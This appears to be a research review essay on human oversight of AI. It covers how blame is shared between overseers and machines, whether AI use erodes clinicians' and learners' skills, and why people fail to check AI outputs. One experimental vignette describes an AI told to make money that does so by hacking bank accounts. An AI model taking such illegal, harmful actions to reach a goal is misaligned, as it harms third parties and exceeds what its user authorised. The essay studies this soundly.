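People acting as jurors judge the overseer most harshly for rejecting a machine that was right. They are more lenient when the overseer followed a machine that was wrong, though many still find fault. Following a machine that was right or rejecting one that was wrong rarely leads to a complaint, because nobody comes to harm. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, point out that there are still too few negligence cases involving medical AI to study, so this ranking comes from experiments, not court rulings.

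### Experiments that disagree about blame

Outside the courtroom, evidence is mixed on whether a machine shields people from blame. In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) had 149 people at a German university solve ten picture puzzles. Each then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another participant's bonus. Some could delegate to another person, and others to an algorithm programmed to be as accurate as the people in the room. The person whose bonus was at stake could raise or cut the chooser's pay by up to €4.

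When the bonus was lost, people who had relied on their own answers received an average of €0.85, and those who had delegated to the algorithm received €1.30. Delegating to a person made little difference (€0.83, against €0.73 for using one's own answers). This suggests that delegating to a machine, unlike delegating to a person, softens other people's reactions to a failure.

The evidence for that is thin, though. Even failures earned a small reward on average, so delegators had little punishment to escape. The €0.44 gap in the algorithm group was only just statistically significant. Comparing the two kinds of delegator directly gives a gap of €0.47 with a standard error of about €0.38, which could easily be due to chance. Participants did not take advantage of the effect either. They delegated to the algorithm 56% of the time and to a person 46% of the time, a difference that could also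 be due to chance. Those who thought they had done badly on the puzzles delegated more. Participants earned no significant extra credit for a success that came from their own work.

In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams*, Nyilasy and colleagues found that people held a human 7 to 14 points more responsible for a team's mistake, on a scale from 0 to 100, when the other member was an AI than when it was another human. Across four experiments, about 1,800 people read about a two-member team at a bank whose loan decisions had gone wrong, for example by discriminating against applicants. The story left unclear which member had caused the problem. Participants held the human more responsible even when they imagined being that human themselves. The researchers attribute this to participants seeing the AI as confined to its assigned role, which made the human seem to be the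 one who could have acted differently.

People can also blame the AI more than the human. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) described a user who told an AI to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. On a 100-point scale, participants rated the AI's blame at 78 and the user's at 45. In a second experiment, some participants read that the user had also told the AI to hack the accounts. They rated the user's blame at 87 and the AI's at 47.

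These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments made different comparisons. Carro and Lagnado compared a user with an AI in the same story, while Nyilasy and colleagues compared a human who had an AI teammate with one who had a human teammate. A user could get less blame than the AI but more than they would have with a human partner. Carro and Lagnado also used a separate scale for each party, so participants could blame the AI without blaming the user less, and someone who had only asked for money still got 45 points.

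It also matters whether people know who made the harmful choice. In the hacking story, participants knew whether the user or the AI had picked the illegal method, and they mostly blamed the one that had. In the bank story they did not know, so they may have assumed that humans are in charge of machines. Autonomy does not fully explain the results, because when Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles of the human and the AI, participants saw the human as more of a cause even when both had done the same thing.

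An overseer who approves a bad output falls somewhere between these stories. The machine produced the harmful action, but the overseer saw it and allowed it. Someone who approved a plan to hack bank accounts would probably get more blame than a user who never saw the plan.

### Judging oneself and judging others

The answer may also depend on who is judging. Dong and Bocian (2024), in *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias*, asked about half of their 587 American participants to imagine a person who consulted Delphi, an AI that gives moral verdicts, then kept $8 of a $10 sum and gave a stranger $2. Some imagined that they were this person, and others that it was someone called Riley. Both groups rated the conduct from −50 (very bad) to 50 (very good).

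| Delphi's verdict on the $8/$2 split | Own conduct | Riley's conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | −11.6 | −20.8 |
| Unethical | −18.2 | −12.9 |

The AI's approval made people about 7 points easier on themselves and 8 points harder on Riley. If overseers react the same way, following a machine will feel safer to them than it is. But a further experiment did not find that approval makes outsiders harsher. People judged a selfish choice by someone of the other gender about the same whether an AI had approved it (−7.6) or no AI was involved (−8.6). They were more lenient towards someone of their own gender when an AI had approved the choice (−0.5, compared with −9.9 when no AI was involved).

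Dong and Bocian inferred that people hold an AI more responsible for their own wrongs than for other people's, but didn't ask about responsibility directly. In an experiment about a self-driving car that hit a pedestrian, they asked about the car's abilities, such as how well it could feel its surroundings, and used the answers as a stand-in for responsibility. People rated those abilities at 3.9 out of 7 when they imagined owning the car and at 3.5 when someone else owned it.

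### What mock jurors decide

An overseer worried about a lawsuit needs to know whom a court would hold liable. According to the review *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, traditional legal doctrine puts liability on clinicians, although decisions shared between doctors and software complicate this.

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested how potential jurors would judge a doctor's response to AI advice. American adults read about a doctor who consulted an AI on the dose of a chemotherapy drug for a woman with ovarian cancer. The AI recommended either the standard dose or five times that dose, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the recommendation. The treatment harmed the patient in every version, so the doctor had either followed bad advice or dismissed good advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a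 reasonable physician could have made the same decision, with a higher rating meaning a lower risk of liability.

Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with new participants, including German physicians. German courts appoint independent medical experts and rely heavily on them, so physicians' opinions matter more there than the public's.

| AI's advice | Doctor's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, repeat | German physicians |
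|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 |
| Larger dose | Accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 |
| Larger dose | Rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 |
| Standard dose | Rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 |

In 2020, a doctor who gave the standard dose scored 5.77 if the AI had recommended it and 4.55 if the AI had recommended the larger one. Agreeing with the AI made the same 1.22-point difference for doctors who gave the larger dose. Giving the standard dose instead of the larger one raised the score by only 0.68 points. Agreeing with the AI therefore protected a doctor more than following normal medical practice did, although legal scholars had expected the law to favour normal practice.

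In the American repeat, the AI's agreement made a difference of only 0.42 points. Tacconelli and colleagues treat this as a successful replication, and the four ratings fell in the same order, but the protection was about a third as large. One possible reason is that attitudes to AI have changed. Both studies also excluded many people, mostly for failing attention or comprehension checks, including about a third of the participants in 2020 and nearly half of the Americans in the repeat. Part of the drop may therefore come from differences between the people who remained in each study.

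When the AI recommended the larger dose, accepting its advice and rejecting it received similar ratings in all the later samples. The clearest legal risk comes from rejecting an AI's advice when it matches what most doctors would do.

Radiologists face a similar risk when they overlook something that software has found. Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 people to act as jurors in lawsuits against a radiologist, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). In one case, the radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. About 56% of participants sided with the patient when the case did not mention AI, and 50% did when an AI had also missed the bleeding. When the AI had found it, nearly three quarters sided with the patient, a much larger change than when the AI had missed it.

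Jurors were more forgiving of the doctor when they knew how often the AI's negative results were wrong. In the case where the doctor and the AI had both missed the bleed, this information reduced the share siding with the patient from half to a third. Bernstein suggests that people otherwise tend to think AI "gets everything perfect".

Blame also depended on whether the radiologist had read the scan before seeing the AI's result. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a later study of 282 people by the same group, in which the radiologist always dismissed the AI's correct flag of a bleed. Nearly 75% of participants found that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the flag, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after. The lower figure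 is close to the 56% in the earlier study's version without AI. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether reading twice would also help when the AI misses the abnormality.

These jurors all judged short written cases. A real jury would hear experts from both sides and discuss the case before deciding. Most malpractice claims settle before a jury decides them, but as Tobia and colleagues note, the likely verdict affects how much each side will accept.

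### Why following can be the safe choice

Unequal penalties can make it safer to follow a machine even when the overseer thinks it is probably wrong. Suppose a doctor believes there is a 60% chance that the AI has recommended the wrong dose, and that the wrong dose would do the same harm whichever it is. If the patient comes to harm, the doctor expects a penalty of 40 units for having followed the AI and 100 for having rejected it. The expected penalties are:

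following: 0.6 × 40 = 24

rejecting: 0.4 × 100 = 40

The patient would be better off if the doctor rejected the advice, since the chance of harm would fall from 60% to 40%. But the doctor is safer following it. Rejecting becomes the safer choice only when the chance that the AI is wrong exceeds:

100 / (100 + 40) = 71%

If the penalties were equal, that threshold would be 50%, and the doctor's interest would match the patient's. These penalties are invented, because the mock-juror ratings show which mistake people judge more harshly but not how much larger its penalty would be.

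The same imbalance can reduce scrutiny. If a check could raise the doctor's suspicion from 10% to at most 60%, it would not change the safer choice, so a doctor concerned only with self-protection has no reason to do it. At 90% suspicion, however, rejecting the advice is safer, with an expected penalty of 10 compared with 36 for following it. Tobia and colleagues similarly argue that when a doctor is extremely confident the advice is wrong, a high enough chance of harm could, and should, outweigh the legal incentive to accept it.

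In radiology, the incentive to follow the software depends on what it reports. A radiologist who orders an unnecessary scan because of a false alarm is unlikely to be sued, but one who dismisses a correct alarm may lose in court. It can therefore be safer for the radiologist to order the scan even when the alarm is almost certainly false. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers in the Penn State account, says patients then face anxiety and further tests, and everyone who pays for healthcare shares the expense.

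When the software marks a scan as clear, fear of a lawsuit gives a radiologist with doubts a reason to override it. An extra test is little trouble for the radiologist, while half of the mock jurors sided with the patient when both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed. Liability encourages caution more than deference, but when the software flags a problem, following it is also the cautious choice.

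The article *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey of breast imaging specialists in which over 52% named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. It also reports that some institutions keep the AI's findings permanently with the images, where a patient's lawyer could find an alarm that the radiologist dismissed. But the mock-juror studies observed jurors, not radiologists at work, so they do not show that this fear changes how radiologists treat alarms. Tacconelli and colleagues expect any influence to be partly indirect, through insurers, professional guidance and hospital rules.

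### The moral crumple zone

The doctors in these examples could at least have decided differently, but some people are blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares them to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

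One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of a crucial water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Over a third of the uranium core melted. Managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that set off the accident but had chosen not to shut down the reactor. Even so, newspapers reported "human error". A presidential commission described problems throughout the system, but also wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

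Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects to treating their mistakes as the whole explanation when the control room gave them misleading information. She chose well-known accidents that fit the idea, so her cases show how operators can end up with the blame but not how often they do.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the idea to current AI, arguing that companies use a "human in the loop" to shift liability to users and contractors while disclaiming responsibility for harm further down the line. It also argues that people make poor backups for automation because they become complacent and lose track of events when they are not in active control. The safety driver in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 was such a backup. When Elish wrote her article, the driver was facing a possible manslaughter charge.

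This is compatible with the idea that machines help people escape blame, because the two can apply to different people in the same organisation. A manager who buys an AI system can blame the system, and the company that sells it can blame the overseer. The overseer is the person closest to the harm and has nobody further down the chain to blame.

Following a machine can also reduce an overseer's blame without removing it. Half of the mock jurors sided against the radiologist even when the AI had also missed the bleed, but far more did when the AI had found it. Someone who expects to be blamed for any failure still has a reason to choose the mistake that people forgive more easily. Radiologists who can examine the scan themselves have much more control than the operators at Three Mile Island did, so blaming them may be fair.

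Blame can also shift to people because a court cannot make software pay damages. Suppose jurors think an AI deserves 40% of the fault, the company that made it 35% and the overseer 25%. If the law lets them divide fault only between the company and the overseer, and they keep the same proportions, the overseer's share rises to about 42% (25 / 60). *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) calls this shift "blame leakage" and studies it by comparing how mock jurors divide fault when they can assign some to the AI and when they cannot.

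Overseers may not notice that they are in this position. In the drone simulation by Faas and colleagues, people whose options the AI had narrowed to one felt less responsible for the crash, but they did not hold the AI or its developer any more responsible. Outsiders may assign blame differently when they hear about others involved. When Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer to the hacking story, participants saw the developer as a major cause of the harm and the user as less of a cause. An account of an accident that mentions only the machine and its operator therefore probably makes the operator look more responsible than a fuller account would.

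## Whether using AI weakens the skill to check it

Checking AI outputs takes skill as well as willingness, so an overseer who accepts the blame for errors and wants to catch them all can still miss most of them. The main alternative to the responsibility explanation is that scrutiny weakens because people who rely on AI lose the ability to tell good outputs from bad ones.

People learn to recognise mistakes largely by doing the work, getting it wrong and finding out why. When a machine does the work, they get less of this practice. As their judgment weakens, they have more reason to rely on the machine, which reduces their practice further. Meanwhile the machine improves, so the errors it still makes are increasingly ones that only an expert would spot. Blaming people for missed errors does not fix this, because someone who examines every output but can recognise only 30% of errors will catch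 only 30%, whatever the penalty. They may also not notice that their skill has declined, because if they see few errors, they will conclude that the machine makes few.

Pilots faced this problem long before radiologists and programmers did. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) describes a 2014 report by Casner and colleagues that flying skills deteriorate in automated cockpits when pilots seldom practise them, especially mental skills such as navigating and remembering procedures. Losing these skills also makes a pilot a worse overseer, because a pilot who has lost track of the aircraft's position cannot tell whether the autopilot is taking it the wrong way.

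### Lost, never learned or not used

Suppose a radiologist who has worked with AI for a year does badly on a day when the software is down. The radiologist may have lost a skill (deskilling), or may have trained with the software and never learned to work without it. Or the radiologist may still have the skill but have got used to searching less carefully. Three tests without AI would distinguish these explanations.

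| Cause of poor work without AI | Before using AI | A year later | Retest with a strong reason to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill lost | Good | Poor | Poor |
| Skill never learned | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Skill not used | Good | Poor | Good |

The tests need new cases each time, so that nobody passes from memory. They also need a comparison group that did the same work without AI, because skills and working conditions change over a year anyway.

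A drop in performance when AI is taken away is not enough to show deskilling. Suppose someone gets 70% of answers right alone, 90% with AI and 70% after losing access to it. Their score fell 20 points when the AI was removed, but they are no worse than when they started. If a similar person who practised without AI reached 80%, the AI user missed out on 10 points of learning but still lost no skill. Trattner separates these two comparisons and points out that neither shows whether anyone has fallen below their own starting level.

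### Adenoma detection in Polish clinics

The best-known evidence that using AI weakens skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera. The doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and removes them. AI software marks anything on the screen that looks like one. The doctor still has to spot whatever the software misses, which takes the same skill as working without it.

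Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. From then on, the software was active only on randomly chosen days. The main analysis compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months or so before the software arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists averaged 27.6 years of experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

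Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the software arrived and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The drop (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The days with AI were chosen at random, but the date AI was introduced was not, so other changes that winter could also explain the fall in detection. One big change came on 1 January 2022, when Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. The centres used the spare capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 in the study's first period to 1,382 in its second. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggested that a heavier workload could have left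 doctors tired or short of time. But the extra patients partly replaced people who would have come for screening, so the doctors may not have been much busier. Alternatively, the waiting-list patients may have had fewer adenomas to find.

The results with the software switched on are consistent with that. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those examinations, below the rate before AI was introduced, even though such software raised detection by about 8 percentage points in randomised trials. But the result would be the same if doctors had become less careful on all days. The two centres with the highest detection rates beforehand also had the largest falls, which the researchers acknowledge could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

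Even if the software did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any ability. Osmani doubts that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests the doctors may have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy when the software was on. Someone used to waiting for the software's marker may search just as narrowly when the software is off. How long doctors spent looking would have been a useful clue, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study did not report it.

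Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when working without AI, but they measured none of these. Although their title uses the word "deskilling", this explanation is closer to unwillingness than to lost skill. In a letter published under the same title, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose that doctors may shift their effort from spotting growths to other parts of the job, such as making sure they see the whole bowel. They consider this shift safe as long as hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the software fails. In their reply, Budzyń and two co-authors described the study as a way to generate hypotheses, not a definitive result.

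### Longer studies of colonoscopy

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, found no such decline over three years at a single centre that had installed AI in half of its examination rooms. They compared 4,712 patients, half of them examined with AI, after matching the two groups on their characteristics. In the rooms without AI, doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the software arrived kept getting better at detecting them, and the others showed no significant change.

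Doctors also gain experience over three years, which could hide a loss of skill. They still worked in some rooms without AI, so they never stopped practising without it. The study excluded examinations by novices. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) notes that the research team included developers of the software.

In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (February 2026), Henry and East pointed out that, in the same data, doctors found large adenomas at a higher rate without AI, and invasive cancer at more than double the rate. They suggest that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. Okumura's team answered in *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) that the numbers were small, with 31 cancers found without AI and 16 with it. They also argued that finding growths this large, about two centimetres across on average, was unlikely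 to depend on the software, so the patients in the two groups probably differed in some way that the matching missed.

Part of the gap probably comes from how the researchers calculated the rates. In the reply, the rate of high-grade adenomas, those with the most abnormal cells, is 4.6% without AI and 3.0% with it. But the counts are 79 and 72, in groups of 2,356 patients each. The percentages make sense if they are shares of all the growths found. Software that finds many extra small growths lowers the share that are dangerous, even if doctors find just as many dangerous ones. Per 100 patients, the figures are nearly the same, at 3.4 and 3.1. The gap in cancers is also smaller when measured per 100 patients, but it remains, at 1.3 and 0.7.

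The letters are mainly about whether AI distracts doctors while it is on, not whether it weakens their skill. But the letters also show a weakness in the usual measure of skill, which counts a tiny adenoma the same as a dangerous one. In the Polish study, doctors found advanced adenomas about as often after the software arrived as before (0.063 and 0.062 per examination), so if they missed any adenomas, most were probably less dangerous.

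A Norwegian trial came closer to the tests needed to identify deskilling, because it followed the same people before, during and after their use of AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, tracked 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies and recorded how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm. (Mori also worked on the Polish study.)

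| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's detection rate changed significantly between the first stage and the last. The less experienced doctors' average rose, at least partly because three of those with lower detection rates did few examinations in the last stage. Almost none of the gain remained once the researchers allowed for differences between doctors.

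The trial does not rule out some deskilling. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two. These doctors found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. The trial also had no comparison group that worked without AI throughout.

Pedersen and colleagues say a difference in timing could explain why their results differ from the Polish ones. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so the effect may fade once doctors stop using the software. A drop that fades so easily would suggest a change in habit more than a loss of ability, although working without AI again could also have restored a lost skill.

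### Learning with AI

The evidence is stronger for people who are still learning, because researchers can randomly assign who gets AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half could use a GPT-4o chatbot that could write the full solution, while the others had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

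The programmers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, and those without it averaged 67%. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The AI group was not significantly faster.

The gap was largest on questions about debugging (finding and diagnosing errors in code). Programmers without AI ran into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those with AI, so they got more practice fixing them. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this breakdown, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result.

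Debugging is the part of programming closest to oversight. Someone who receives finished code from an agent needs to notice when something is wrong and work out why, but doesn't need to remember how to write every line. If programmers encounter fewer errors while they learn, they will be less prepared for a job that consists largely of finding them.

How people used the chatbot seems to have mattered a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users into six groups.

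| Use of the chatbot | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% |
| Had it find errors or check the code | 4 | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked about that code | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% |

The 12 people who used the chatbot for explanations averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the programmers who had no AI. Those who left the debugging to the chatbot scored lowest. But the groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the chatbot, so more capable or curious programmers may have both asked for explanations and learned more.

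Nobody in this experiment lost a skill, since nobody knew Trio beforehand. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it can't show whether the AI users would catch up after a few weeks on a real project. Participants also had less reason to learn the library than someone who needed it at work. On the other hand, the experiment used a chatbot, which leaves people more to do than a coding agent does. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), a study of 59 computer science students, found that agents made them more productive but left them with a poorer understanding of the code, which made it harder to extend.

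People may also do worse after using AI because they stop trying. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested this by letting people skip problems. The analysis of their second experiment covered 585 adults who worked on fractions, about half of them with GPT-5 available. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. The AI group solved 71% of these and the others 77%. The AI group also skipped slightly more, 10% against 7%, though that difference could be due to chance. Even if they could have solved all the extra problems they skipped, skipping would explain only about half of the six-point gap.

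The rest of the gap came from wrong answers, but these may also have been due to lack of effort, because people's pay did not depend on being right. Adults do not forget how to do fractions in 15 minutes, so it is more likely that the other group did better because they had just practised on 11 problems. In the AI group, the 61% who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) similarly found that later performance on logic puzzles was more closely linked to how much people had reasoned for themselves than to how often they had asked for help.

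### Use over months and years

Longer studies suggest these gaps in learning can last. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) used data on 26,811 Chinese secondary school students over 30 months, comparing how results changed for students who took up AI at different times. Their homework scores rose by 18% after they took it up, but their scores in monthly closed-book exams fell by 20% within six months. The full effect on entrance exams took about two years to appear. The losses were concentrated among the roughly 80% of AI users who finished their homework exceptionally fast with high marks, which suggests AI was doing it. AI users who spent as long on homework as other students lost little.

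Students chose when to start using AI, and some may have turned to it because they were already losing interest in school. The students were also still being taught new material, so they probably scored lower because they learned less, not because they forgot what they knew.

In a study closer to oversight, people used AI for four weeks to help judge whether claims were true. Trattner reports that Rani and colleagues found people judged better with the AI's help, but the judgments they made before receiving it did not improve. Their accuracy on new items straight after using the AI fell over the four weeks. The study had no comparison group that never used AI, so either boredom or lost skill could explain the decline.

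Other reports of skill loss over time do not test skill. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people in three waves and describes their skills as eroding, but its figures are ratings of how confident they were that they could solve problems and check the AI's answers. The programmers who felt sure about code with hidden defects showed that confidence is a poor measure of skill.

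Failure to learn is therefore much better established than loss of skill. It can show up within an hour, and it mainly affects students and others new to a task who let AI do the work. Among trained clinicians, the review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one, and a change in patients or habits may explain its six-point fall. Pilots' experience makes it likely that experts' skills fade without practice, but none of these studies followed experts through years of working only with AI. The larger risk to oversight may come when today's experts retire and people who learned the job with AI take over the checking.

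## Is scrutiny lost through unwillingness or inability?

An overseer who lets an error through may have been unable to recognise it, or may never have looked. A simple rule, meant only as an illustration with invented numbers, shows why the two are hard to tell apart from the outside. An overseer checks an output when:

p · d · s · L > c + r

The left side is what the overseer expects to gain by checking. It multiplies how likely they think an error is (p), the chance that checking would find it (d), the loss it would cause (L) and the share of that loss they would bear or feel themselves (s). The right side adds the effort of checking (c) to the burden of being responsible for the decision (r). Someone who accepts an output unread can tell themselves that the machine decided, and they may prefer that to studying the output and having to answer for their own view.

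Suppose p is 0.05, d is 0.6, s is 1, L is 100, c is 2 and r is 0. The gain from checking is then 3, which is more than c, so the overseer checks. Any one of five changes would stop them.

| What changes | Expected gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 2 |
| Skill falls (d = 0.3) | 1.5 | 2 |
| The overseer feels half the loss (s = 0.5) | 1.5 | 2 |
| Owning the decision becomes a burden (r = 1.5) | 3 | 3.5 |
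| Trust in the machine rises (p = 0.025) | 1.5 | 2 |
| Checking takes more effort (c = 4) | 3 | 4 |

A manager would see the same behaviour in all five cases, so only an intervention can separate the causes, though not every intervention will. Doubling the loss to 200 would get all five overseers checking again, but the one who had lost skill would catch only 30% of errors, while the others would catch 60%. An experiment that gives people more reason to check should therefore measure whether they catch more errors, not whether they spend longer looking. In Johnson's experiment with the fictional bone disease, higher stakes made people slower but no better at resisting wrong advice, which fits a lack of skill.

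Weak skill can also make people unwilling to check. With the other numbers at their starting values, an overseer who would find 41% of errors gains 2.05 by checking, which is enough to make it worthwhile. One who would find 39% gains 1.95, which is not enough, so they don't check and catch no errors. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) shows that small differences in skill also cause such jumps in a much more general model, whose workers have no psychological bias and judge the AI's error rate correctly. These workers can still check too little, because they weigh their own losses and not their employer's. In the worked example, a worker has 14 units at stake on each task and the employer has 26, so the worker's stake is about 0.54 of the employer's.

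### Wrong answers to reasoning problems

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested whether people catch more of a chatbot's errors when they have more reason to. The paper distinguishes cognitive surrender, adopting an AI's answer uncritically, from cognitive offloading, giving a tool part of a task while staying in charge of the reasoning.

In three experiments, 1,372 people worked on seven problems, each with a wrong answer that comes to mind quickly. In the best-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 by itself. The ball actually costs 5 cents. A person who thinks to check a suggested answer to a problem like this needs only simple arithmetic.

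Most participants could consult a chatbot running GPT-4o as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some problems and the tempting wrong one to others, at random, with a short explanation either way. In the first experiment, 359 people took part in a laboratory, about a third without the chatbot. People without it solved 45.8% of the problems, while people with it solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when its answer was wrong.

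People with access to the chatbot consulted it on just over half of the problems. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time. They were also more confident in their answers than people without it (77% against 65%), even though about half of the answers it gave them were wrong.

The second experiment gave some people only 30 seconds per problem. Their unaided accuracy was 32.6%, against 46.9% for people with no limit, but they followed wrong answers at about the same rate (72.3% and 74.6%).

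In the third experiment, 238 of 450 people earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned right after each problem whether their answer was correct. The others got neither pay nor feedback. Everyone also solved one problem without the chatbot.

| | No pay or feedback | Pay and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected, when consulted | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Right answers rejected, when consulted | 12.4% | 7.8% |
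| Accuracy when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Accuracy when the chatbot was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Accuracy on the unaided problem | 42.4% | 64.2% |

People given pay and feedback rejected more wrong answers and fewer right ones, so they had not simply become more suspicious. Their d′, a measure of how well they could tell right answers from wrong ones, rose from about 0.3 to 1.2. Random assignment makes it unlikely that one group reasoned much better than the other at the start, and nobody regains a lost skill over seven problems. Much of the unpaid group's deference was therefore not due to inability.

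Shaw and Nave's study doesn't show that people defer to AI to avoid responsibility. Their definition of cognitive surrender includes deferring "responsibility" to the AI, but they didn't measure how responsible people felt, and they leave personal accountability for later research. They also count every case where someone followed a wrong AI answer as surrender, even though some people may have worked through the problem and still got it wrong.

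The experiment combined pay and feedback, so it can't show which mattered. Pay gives people more to lose from an error. Feedback shows them how often the chatbot errs and may also teach them to be wary of obvious answers, which is close to a gain in skill.

The combination also improved people's performance by 21.8 points when they solved problems alone, compared with 14.8 points when the chatbot was wrong. Wrong answers therefore did at least as much harm to the paid group as to the unpaid one, relative to unaided work. The comparison is imprecise because each person solved only one problem unaided, but it suggests that people were thinking harder in general more than they were checking the chatbot more closely.

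Even with pay and feedback, people followed 57.7% of the chatbot's wrong answers when they consulted it. Some of them probably couldn't do better, because this group still failed more than a third of the problems they attempted without the chatbot. In the first experiment, people who did better on a two-minute reasoning test were much less likely to follow wrong answers. There was no such link in the second experiment, although that analysis also counted how often people followed right answers. When Shaw and Nave pooled all the experiments, reasoning ability did protect people from following wrong answers.

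### Pay without feedback

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) came closer to changing motivation alone in a series of experiments with 3,132 people, reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. They asked participants about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. Some could get advice from a language model, which the researchers chose because it got nearly all of these questions wrong.

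In the last two experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. They received no feedback. Trying harder does little to help people remember a film, and people without the AI got 27% or 28% right whether or not money was at stake. Pay raised accuracy from 11% to 16% among people who could ask for the AI's advice, and from 7% to 14% among those who saw the advice automatically.

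The paid participants knew no more about films than the unpaid ones, so they must have made better use of what they knew. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that "what AI changes is willingness, not capacity", but that's too strong, because pay closed only about a third of the gap between people with and without the AI. In an earlier experiment in the series, pay also raised accuracy among people without the AI, from 28% to 33%. Someone who had never seen the film also had nothing to compare the advice with.

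Even a person who knew nothing about films could have declined to answer. When money was at stake, people without the AI declined about 40% of the time, compared with 7% or 8% for people with it. Ignorance of films can't explain that difference, because the researchers assigned people to the groups at random. Honest trust in the AI can explain it, since a person who believes the AI's answer has no reason to decline.

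### Trust, effort and attention

Trust probably wasn't the whole explanation. In the experiment where people had to ask for advice, those with money at stake asked 4.5 times out of six, compared with 5.3 for those without. Someone who considered the AI the better source should have wanted its advice at least as much when a wrong answer was expensive. Some people may have asked less often because they saw no point in asking, but others seem to have had doubts that they ignored when nothing was at stake.

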